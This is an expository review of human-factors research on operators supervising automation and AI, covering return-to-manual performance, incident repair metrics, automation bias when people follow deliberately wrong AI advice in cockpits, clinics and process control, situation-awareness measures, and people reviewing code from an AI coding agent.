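Splitting the work between two people can also mean that one notices a problem and the other has to act on it. In a later study in the same series, operators drove a ground robot along a border fence. When one person drove and another watched for hazards, the pair identified obstacles after 4 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for one person doing both jobs. But the pairs sometimes stopped the robot late, because the person who saw the hazard had to tell the driver first.

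### Returning to manual control

Return-to-manual performance is how well an operator does a task by hand after losing the automation. In AutoCAMS, Manzey and colleagues measured it by removing the aid for a final 40-minute block and comparing each person's scores with those from a first block without the aid. Performance declined only among people who had used the most automated aid, and only in out-of-target time, so measuring fault identification time alone would have missed the decline.

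That comparison is biased because people have had more practice by the final block. Fault identification time got shorter between the two blocks. A group that works by hand throughout can show how much improvement to expect from practice alone.

In Griffiths and colleagues' 2025 air traffic control experiment, the automation stayed on but missed two conflicts in each of three half-hour scenarios. They measured return-to-manual accuracy as the share of these conflicts that the student resolved, and return-to-manual response time as how long the student took to resolve them. Resolving a conflict took only a few clicks to make one aircraft climb 1,000 feet, so the students probably spent most of the response time noticing and judging the conflict. The AutoCAMS participants, by contrast, knew that their aid had gone.

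Students who had used the higher degree of automation, which moved aircraft apart by itself, took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The students with the lower degree of automation also raised more false alarms about pairs of aircraft that would pass close to each other safely. They may have been faster partly because they acted on weaker evidence. But they had more opportunities for false alarms, because their software highlighted those harmless pairs and required them to judge each one.

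The researchers also wanted to know whether they could predict poor performance a few minutes ahead, so that a future system might adjust the automation in time. The simulation paused every three minutes while students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each failure, the researchers averaged the two most recent ratings and compared that average with the student's usual level and with other students' ratings.

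When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who usually resolved 80% of them would then resolve about 70%. An extra point of fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4, while an extra point of trust raised them by a factor of 1.36. None of these ratings predicted response time in the combined analysis of both groups.

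These predictions are not yet a sound basis for adjusting automation. Four ratings, each compared in two ways and tested against two measures, make 16 tests, so some of the results may be due to chance. The 2025 experiment also did not reproduce the same group's earlier finding that rising trust made people slower. It may be more useful for now to know that, as in the steering experiment, most of the variation in response time (about 85%) was within individuals, so choosing faster operators would again help only in part.

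### Reorganising after a failure

When several people share the work, they recover from a fault partly by changing who does what. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, tried to time this change directly in two experiments, with 22 and 30 teams. In each team, a navigator and a photographer worked with a pilot to fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was a computer program, but a trained experimenter played the part and could make it fail on cue.

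In some failures, the pilot's altitude and speed readings disappeared for seven minutes, and the other team members had to supply the information by text chat. In other failures, the pilot misunderstood messages or flew off before the photographer had taken the picture.

Every second, the computer recorded the combined state of the team's messages, controls and aircraft. The researchers then calculated how varied these states were over a moving two-minute window, using the entropy formula

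H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the window spent in each state. If the system stays in one state, H is 0. If it divides its time equally among four states, H is 2. A rise in H after a failure suggests that the team is doing something different. The researchers timed when H first rose above a threshold, when it peaked and when it last fell back.

In both experiments, H was higher during failures than in routine flight. In the first experiment, when the pilot misbehaved, teams in which the aircraft's H peaked sooner tended to photograph targets more efficiently. The correlation was −0.33, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in efficiency. When displays failed, the correlations were weaker, and in some cases slower reorganisation was associated with better results. In the second experiment, the correlations were stronger for complex failures such as a simulated cyberattack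 (up to about −0.5), but some were again in the opposite direction.

These times need careful interpretation. Each value of H covers two minutes, which blurs the moment of change. The researchers also set the threshold from the values of H during the same failure so that every failure would produce all three times. Even a team that hardly changed its behaviour would receive a reorganisation time. A confused team may also produce many different states.

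Grimm and colleagues also scored recovery more simply, by subtracting a team's efficiency score on the target affected by the failure from its score on the next target. One team went from 622 to 935 points, a gain of 313, while another went from 938 to 974, a gain of only 36. The first team gained more only because the failure had lowered its score further. Researchers who measure recovery this way should therefore also report how far performance fell.

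### Averages in computing

Companies that run online services summarise their response to failures with two averages. Mean time to detect is the average time from the start of a failure until the team becomes aware of it. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (Bayyavarapu, 2026) defines mean time to repair, or MTTR, as the average time from then until the service works again. The "R" can also stand for "recover" or "resolve", and the starting point varies. *Incident Metrics*, a page of the software company GitLab's handbook, measures from when customers are first affected until the effect on them has been mitigated. If a service fails at 10:00, the team notices at 10:20 and customers can use the service again at 10:50, the repair time is 30 minutes by Bayyavarapu's definition and 50 minutes by GitLab's.

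Disruption can continue after the failed part is repaired. Bayyavarapu describes an outage of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, during which the software company HubSpot put tasks such as scheduled emails into a backup queue. Amazon announced that its service was restored at 3:50 p.m., but HubSpot did not clear the queue until 9:11 p.m., more than five hours later.

These averages also combine the work of people and machines. Monitoring software may detect a failure and an engineer may diagnose it before servers restart or a database rebuilds itself. An hour's repair could consist of 5 minutes of diagnosis and 55 minutes of waiting for machines, or the reverse. A better diagnostic tool could save a lot of time in the second case but little in the first. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's system for automating the steps of an investigation, therefore separates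 the time until the service is healthy from the hours that engineers spend on the failure. It reports that the system reduced MTTR by 20% on average.

Even a consistently defined average can be too unstable to show whether a change has helped, because a few very long failures dominate it. For example, nine failures of 30 minutes and one of 20 hours have a mean of 147 minutes, although none lasted close to that long. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič (2021) used simulations to argue that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) considers it a mistake to abandon them and used similar simulations to find out how many incidents are needed to detect a change.

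Average repair time can vary widely by chance. If the standard deviation of repair times is twice their mean, the average of 50 incidents has a standard error of 28% of the mean, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 40%. A company with 50 incidents a quarter could therefore cut its expected repair time by 20% and still see its quarterly average rise.

### Engineers working with AI agents

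Companies now use these measures to judge whether AI agents help engineers deal with failures. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed eight engineers at Amazon Web Services who took turns handling incidents. For each incident, an agent searched the team's written procedures and the system's logs, then posted a first assessment. The engineers decided what to do. The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks.

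The agent usually posted its first comment within 36 seconds, but incidents often stayed open for days. For incidents that began with an automatic alarm, the weekly mean time to resolve fell from 12.9 days in the third week to less than a day in the eighth. In the second half of the study, it jumped from about one day to nearly nine from one week to the next. The study had no comparison group without the agent, so these figures cannot show whether the agent helped. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that many outside factors affect the time to resolve, and say they would have liked to measure the time to diagnosis instead.

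Ghosh and colleagues had far more data from Meta, where several thousand incidents involved the Diviner agent. Diviner investigates possible causes and shows engineers the evidence, but cannot carry out a remedy. In teams whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for it, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower when engineers used the agent (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). In teams without such procedures, the time was only 0–10% lower.

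Incidents were not assigned to the agent at random, so engineers may have used it more for some kinds of incident than others. Ghosh and colleagues say that differences in staffing or monitoring could also have contributed. The narrow confidence interval does not account for these possible differences. They also compared Diviner with a general-purpose agent on the same past incidents, but without engineers, so that experiment cannot show how much faster a team becomes.

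The agent found the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and gave useful direction in 60%. It produced its first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes and a final conclusion after about 15. If the 52% reduction is even partly due to the agent, engineers probably saved time in some incidents even without a complete diagnosis, since knowing which subsystem is at fault can be enough to choose a remedy.

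Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation was only about 15% lower, a much smaller difference than in elapsed time. This may be because the agent mainly reduced waiting time. It can start gathering evidence before the right experts have joined the investigation.

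## Errors of omission, errors of commission and wrong repairs

Fault identification time includes the delay from any wrong repair orders but does not show how many there were, so researchers count errors separately. They most often count omission errors, where the operator fails to act on a fault because the automation did not point it out, and commission errors, where the operator follows wrong advice from the automation. Psychologists call the tendency to make these errors automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines commission errors to include both following the advice without checking it against other information and following it despite seeing contrary information.

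### Errors that neither term covers

An operator can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with silent or misleading automation. These examples are set in the space capsule of AutoCAMS:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | A valve sticks, the aid stays silent and the operator does nothing |
| Commission | A valve leaks, the aid displays "blocked valve" and the operator orders that repair |
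| Wrong diagnosis | Working without an aid, the operator mistakes the leak for a blockage |
| Right diagnosis, wrong action | The operator recognises the leak but picks the wrong repair from the menu |
| Switching off working automation | A sensor is defective, and the operator blames the oxygen controller and turns it off |
| Rejecting correct advice | The aid correctly displays "leak" and the operator orders a repair for a blockage |

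In the autopilot experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots had to call out which axis had failed, pitch or roll, and disconnect that part of the autopilot. Gawron lists three wrong responses: misidentifying the axis, disengaging the wrong axis and disengaging the whole autopilot. Misidentifying the axis is a wrong diagnosis. Disengaging the wrong axis could follow from a wrong diagnosis or from pressing the wrong switch after a correct one, and a researcher could tell which only from the call-out.

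Disengaging the whole autopilot removes the failed axis but also switches off the one that still works, leaving the pilot to fly both by hand a few hundred feet above the ground. Some pilots might defend this as a precaution, so experimenters need to decide in advance whether to count it as an error.

### Errors out of how many?

Suppose an aid diagnoses 100 faults and gets 5 wrong, and the operator follows it in 2 of those 5. The operator's commission error rate is 2% of all faults, but 40% of the faults where the operator needed to overrule the aid.

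If the aid is right in a share r of faults and the operator follows a share g of its wrong advice, the operator makes this kind of wrong repair in a share (1 − r)g of all faults. A plant manager can use this overall rate to predict how often such repairs will occur, while g measures how well the operator catches the aid's mistakes. If engineers improve the aid until it is wrong in only 1 fault out of 100, the overall rate falls from 2% to 0.4% even if the operator is no better at catching mistakes. However, g is estimated from few cases. With 2 errors in 5 opportunities, its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 85%.

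The rate of rejecting correct advice is calculated over the 95 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. If an operator rejects 4 of these diagnoses and follows 2 of the 5 wrong ones, they reject good advice twice as many times as they follow bad advice. But they reject only about 4% of the good advice and follow 40% of the bad.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports how often 1,592 members of the American public and a sample of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong advice from an AI or rejected correct advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. How far this shows a tendency to reject advice depends on how often the advice was correct, because more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it. The experiment could not measure omission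 errors because it never gave people a chance to correct something that the AI had not raised.

An error rate depends on which assessments are included in the calculation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each image. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. This error was possible only when the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The 560 also include assessments that don't meet those conditions, so the rate among those that do must be higher than 7%.

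Another possible denominator is the number of answers that the advice changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. There were 67 such changes, and 57% of them were from right to wrong. The experts' estimates were still more accurate on average with the AI. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the correct percentage without changing whether the answer counts as right or wrong.

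An operator can order several wrong repairs for one fault, so the error rate depends on whether it is calculated per order or per fault. For example, an operator might order the right repair at once for eight of ten faults, after one wrong order for the ninth, and after four wrong orders for the tenth. Five of the 15 orders would then be wrong (33%), but only two of the ten faults would have a wrong first order (20%). The second figure is the better measure of diagnosis, because one wrong guess at a difficult fault often leads to more.

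### The same events with and without an aid

To call a missed fault an omission error, a researcher needs some evidence that the operator would have caught it without the automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick designed an experiment to provide this, which they published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another 6. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were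 always accurate.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided score for the six wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other scores from the total.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | About 6 (100%) |
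| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% for students without the aid. These figures count only events that drew no response, because Skitka treated any response, even a wrong one, as proof that the student had noticed the event. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. About 23% of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

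On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, but they were right 94% of the time. Too much faith in the aid therefore does not seem to explain the students' errors. Students who followed more wrong instructions tended to agree more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). However, they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

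Skitka then tested possible remedies with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. On average they missed 31% of the events that the aid did not flag and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals, although two people who each miss 31% of events independently should both miss only about 10%. The experimenters gave the second person arithmetic to do, which may partly explain this result. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help either.

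Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the share of wrong instructions they followed to 43%, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but had no significant effect on omissions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* later concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a one-third reduction in commission errors seems worthwhile.

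Professional pilots also make commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

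### Following a wrong diagnosis

Skitka's aid indicated which button to press. Many aids give only a diagnosis and leave that decision to the operator, which might make the aids' errors less harmful. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches while ice formed on the aircraft.

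Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane lose lift, and the two require nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than those without an aid, even though, as Manzey and colleagues point out, these pilots could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice did not fit.

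Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had nine pilots, so the direction of the difference between the displays is more trustworthy than its size. But Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment on military command decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific option.

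Manzey and colleagues report that 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in two process-control studies that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008. These are percentages of people, while Skitka's 65% is the percentage of wrong instructions that students followed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Nearly all of Skitka's aided students made at least one commission error, because each had six chances to do so.

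The reported rates at which people follow wrong advice, 21% and 75%, differ too much for any one figure to be quoted as the rate, especially since the higher one comes from a study of only 24 people.

### Physicians with wrong AI advice

In several recent trials, researchers deliberately put errors into the AI advice they gave professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use and evaluate AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

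Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians with the altered recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

That average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the altered advice did not affect the other three, the drop on the altered cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. These estimates are rough, because a physician who caught one error might have become suspicious of good advice too and lost points on the unaltered cases.

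A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce this loss. Seventy-two physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because everyone received some wrong advice, the trial cannot show how much of the original loss the traffic light recovered.

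Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

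Other groups have followed wrong advice less often. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for recording what people accept. The paper contrasts its findings with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind when classifying images.

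### Is it a bias?

One objection to the term "automation bias" is that following a usually correct aid can be rational. Suppose an aid's diagnoses are right 95% of the time and the operator's own are right 91% of the time, about what people without an aid achieved in AutoCAMS. If their mistakes are independent, the aid will be right and the operator wrong in 0.95 × 0.09, or 8.6%, of faults, and the reverse will be true in 0.05 × 0.91, or 4.6%. When they disagree, the aid is therefore nearly twice as likely to be right. An operator who always follows the aid will be correct in 95% of faults instead of 91%, but will also follow it every time it is wrong, which is a commission error rate of 100%.

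This argument does not apply directly to Skitka's students, because their gauges were never wrong. Anyone who saw a gauge contradict the aid should have believed the gauge. But looking at the gauges took attention away from the joystick. A check that always reveals a wrong instruction is worth making when the probability that the instruction is wrong, times the harm of following it, exceeds the harm from the distraction. With 6% of instructions wrong, following a wrong one has to do at least 17 times as much harm as the distraction. At the students' own estimate of 18%, it has to do only 5.5 times as much. As Skitka describes it, the task assigned no value to either harm, so the commission errors alone cannot prove that the students were irrational.

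In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Here too, the reason may be laziness or a sensible judgment that one more correct label wasn't worth the effort.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the related term "over-reliance" misrepresents why people miss things when an alerting system is silent. They say the term therefore encourages organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

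The best reply is to set aside the question of rationality and compare how people with and without the aid perform on the same events. Skitka's figures, 41% with the aid and 3% without it, allow this comparison, as does the finding that pilots with a wrong icing display did worse than pilots with none. Whatever its cause, the difference measures how much worse people perform on those events when they have an aid that fails than when they have no aid.

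By this standard the 2025 physician trial is incomplete, because its control group received correct advice instead of no advice. If physicians would have scored 60% on the altered cases without advice, 60% with wrong advice and 85% with correct advice, the trial would have found a 25-point gap even though wrong advice had not lowered scores. The mammogram figures have the same limitation, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones.

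Where a separate unaided group is impractical, researchers can use each person's own earlier answer as the baseline. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These losses are much smaller than the gaps in the mammogram experiment. This may be partly because people are slower to give up an answer they have already committed to. If so, the method underestimates the effect of an aid that gives its advice first.

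For numerical judgements, the earlier answer also makes it possible to measure how far someone moved. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, though family doctors using an AI to assess cancer risk averaged 0.54. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate, and a high weight is an error only if the advice was worse than that estimate.

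### What an error costs

A count of errors gives a needless valve repair and a missed oxygen leak equal weight. This can easily determine whether an aid looks worthwhile, as Skitka's results show. Students with the aid made fewer errors overall, about 11 against 16 for students without it. But about six of their errors came at the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, and students without the aid made almost none there. If an error at one of those events is weighted more than about 1.8 times as heavily as an error at one of the other 88, the group with the aid did worse.

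The events in that simulation were all of the same kinds, so there was no reason to weight them differently. There may be reason to in a real plant, because the faults that an aid misses or misdiagnoses are often unusual ones that its designers did not foresee, and these may also be harder to recover from.

Errors of the same type can also differ in severity. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit for half of the images. The time limit did not make wrong advice overturn correct answers more often, but the replacement answers were further from the truth, an effect that a count of these errors would have missed.

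The harm an error does also depends on how soon someone discovers it. In AutoCAMS, an operator who orders the wrong repair soon knows it because the warning light stays red. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may get no such signal for weeks. Experimenters can partly measure this effect by recording how long each error lasted and how far the process moved out of range before someone corrected it. In a simulator, they can also let the fault continue after a wrong repair instead of ending the trial at the first response.

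## What operators check before they accept or reject the automation

Suppose an operator orders a repair for a blocked valve because the aid recommended it, when the valve is actually leaking. The operator may never have opened the flow reading that would have revealed the leak, may have opened it without taking it in, or may have noticed that it contradicted the aid and trusted the aid anyway. Each case counts as one commission error, but the remedies differ. A reminder to check the flow might help an operator who never opened the reading, but not one who opened it without taking it in.

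Detection rates, response times and error counts are outcome measures, which record whether and when the team dealt with a fault. Process measures record what the operator did, knew and felt during the task, and can help explain the outcome.

### Time spent checking and evidence inspected

Manzey and colleagues define verification time as the time from the master alarm to the operator's first repair order, whether or not that order is correct. Fault identification time runs from the alarm to the first correct order. If an operator orders a wrong repair after 20 seconds and the right one after 50, the verification time is 20 seconds and the fault identification time is 50. If the first order is correct, the two times are equal, so a time of 20 seconds could reflect either a fast diagnosis or a hasty check.

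A short verification time could mean that the operator is skilled, that the fault was easy to confirm, or that the operator accepted the advice without checking anything. A long verification time may include time spent on other work, such as recording carbon dioxide levels.

The share of necessary information inspected is more specific. For each fault, the researchers work out which readings a person needs to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt, then count how many of these the operator opened before the first repair order. An operator who opens three of four scores 75%. In AutoCAMS, the simplest faults require two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest require two readings and two interventions in the system, because two possible diagnoses otherwise look the same.

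That score treats all the readings as equally important. If the unopened reading is the only one that contradicts the aid, an operator with 75% had no more chance of catching the mistake than one with 0%. The computer also records only that a reading was on the screen, not that anyone understood it. And someone has to know beforehand which evidence is necessary, which is feasible for nine known malfunctions but much harder for software that could be wrong in ways nobody has listed.

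### Awareness and workload

Researchers measure situation awareness to find out what operators understood. The most widely used definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving information, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For a leaking valve, the three levels could be seeing that the pressure is low, understanding that gas is escaping, and expecting the pressure to leave its range within a minute.

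Experimenters can measure operators' awareness by asking questions that have right answers. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments and asks about its present and future state. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while operators keep working, and also times their answers.

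Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 systematic reviews of such methods and found the most support for SAGAT. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. These percentages assume that the expected differences were real. If a new display did not change awareness and SAGAT correctly found no effect, the study counted against SAGAT.

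Questions can also disturb the task. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM worsened performance or workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT. Some reviewers nevertheless consider SAGAT's freezes intrusive. In fault management, a question can also reveal the fault, since an operator who has just been asked about oxygen pressure will probably look at the oxygen next.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier and less disruptive, but in most studies that Moens and colleagues cover, these ratings did not correlate significantly with SAGAT scores. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people may rate their awareness higher after a success. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on displays that show what automation is doing and why. In one experiment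 that used both methods, SAGAT scores improved when the display showed more, but self-ratings did not.

Eye tracking requires no questions, but it records where people look, so at best it measures perception. Only four of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation.

Researchers usually measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, an evaluation of infusion pumps with critical-care nurses, describes it as six ratings from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well people think they did, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number is worse on all six scales. Manzey and colleagues used the average of the six ratings.

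Averaging workload ratings can obscure which rating changed. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, a more informative display raised the average workload score mainly because participants rated physical demand higher, although the display had only added text. The experimenters suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

A low workload score can also mean either that the aid is doing useful work or that the operator has stopped checking it. In a control-room experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, also in that review, licensed nuclear operators supervised automation that was starting up a plant. Some had extra displays showing what the automation was doing. Their workload ratings, awareness scores and success at the start-up were no different, but they verified less information about the plant and detected fewer process deviations than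 the others.

### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

Manzey and colleagues used several of these measures in their 2012 experiment with 56 engineering students. After a long training session and a test of their knowledge, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks of AutoCAMS, with six ordinary faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, 14 students continued by hand, while the other 42 were split into three equal groups, each using one of the three aids, which differed in degree of automation.

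The aids diagnosed all 18 ordinary faults in these blocks correctly. The fourth block ended with a seventh fault, which the aids misdiagnosed. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aids clearly helped with ordinary faults. In the first block, when everyone worked by hand, the groups' first repair orders were correct for 81% to 87% of faults. With an aid, this rose to about 100%, while the students who continued by hand reached 91%. The aided groups also identified faults faster and controlled the oxygen better.

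| Aid | Fault identification time | Out-of-target time | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, recommendations and actions | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Out-of-target time was unsurprisingly shorter with the most automated aid, which also controlled the oxygen. Identification time was shorter too, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment. Nearly every first repair order was correct, so identification time was practically the same as verification time. The students with the most automated aid seem to have been faster mainly because they accepted the diagnosis sooner. Part of the gap may also have arisen because the other groups had to carry out some actions by hand.

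They did not seem careless, however. Students in the three aided groups made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this share held steady from block to block. Their inspection of relevant but nonessential readings declined, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. The main weakness was in checking the hardest faults, where students with the most automated aid usually opened the right readings but tended to skip the interventions needed to rule out the other diagnosis.

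Workload ratings fell most with the most automated aid, and the students who used it also improved fastest at remembering to record carbon dioxide levels. An evaluation that ended before the seventh fault would therefore have shown that the operators were accurate, fast and relaxed, and that they made nearly all the necessary checks.

When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The three aids misled five, six and seven students. The differences between the aids were not significant, so the experiment does not show which aid is safest.

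### Looking without seeing

Seven of the 18 misled students had skipped at least one check needed to expose the aid's mistake. The other 11 had made all the necessary checks but still ordered the wrong repair. The misled students had not made significantly fewer of these checks than the students who caught the mistake.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Before the seventh fault, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading, so reading time on ordinary faults could not have predicted who would be misled. The extra time does not prove that reading more slowly prevents errors, because students may have slowed down after noticing a contradiction.

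Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the misled students had looked at the readings without taking them in. But some might have seen that the readings contradicted the aid and quickly decided to trust it anyway, which would produce the same clicks and similar times. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student had to report which readings they had checked and what these had shown.

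Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis:

| What the misled students had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Skipped at least one necessary check | 6 |
| Made every check but could not correctly report the evidence | 4 |
| Made every check, knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the evidence said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 recalled all the necessary information they had checked. These results support the idea of looking without seeing, but they rest on four people and their memory. A student who noticed the low flow and then accepted the diagnosis might have later misremembered the reading to match the diagnosis.

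The second experiment also tested whether experiencing a failure makes people more careful. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure.

Among students who worked through a longer session, an early failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale. Trust recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but it never reached the level of students who had seen no early failure. The students with an early failure did not check less as their trust recovered. They made 97.4% of the necessary checks throughout, compared with 92.0% for the others.

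It is less clear that the extra checking protected them. Most of the benefit of an early failure came from the short sessions, in which the aid gave only five correct diagnoses before the critical mistake:

| Correct diagnoses before the mistake | Misled, no earlier failure | Misled, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had experienced an early failure still checked more than the other students, but about as many of them were misled. The numbers are too small to establish that the protection from an early failure fades, but they give little reason to treat a high checking score as a guarantee against being misled.

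After operators experience an automation failure, their checking may also improve only for the function that failed. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, missed alarms did not make people less complacent about the aid's diagnoses.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

AutoCAMS operators learn in training which readings confirm which fault, but people who review software written by an AI agent usually have to decide for themselves what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues followed 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python as they did this.

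Each participant completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In every task, an AI coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automated checks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the checks and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

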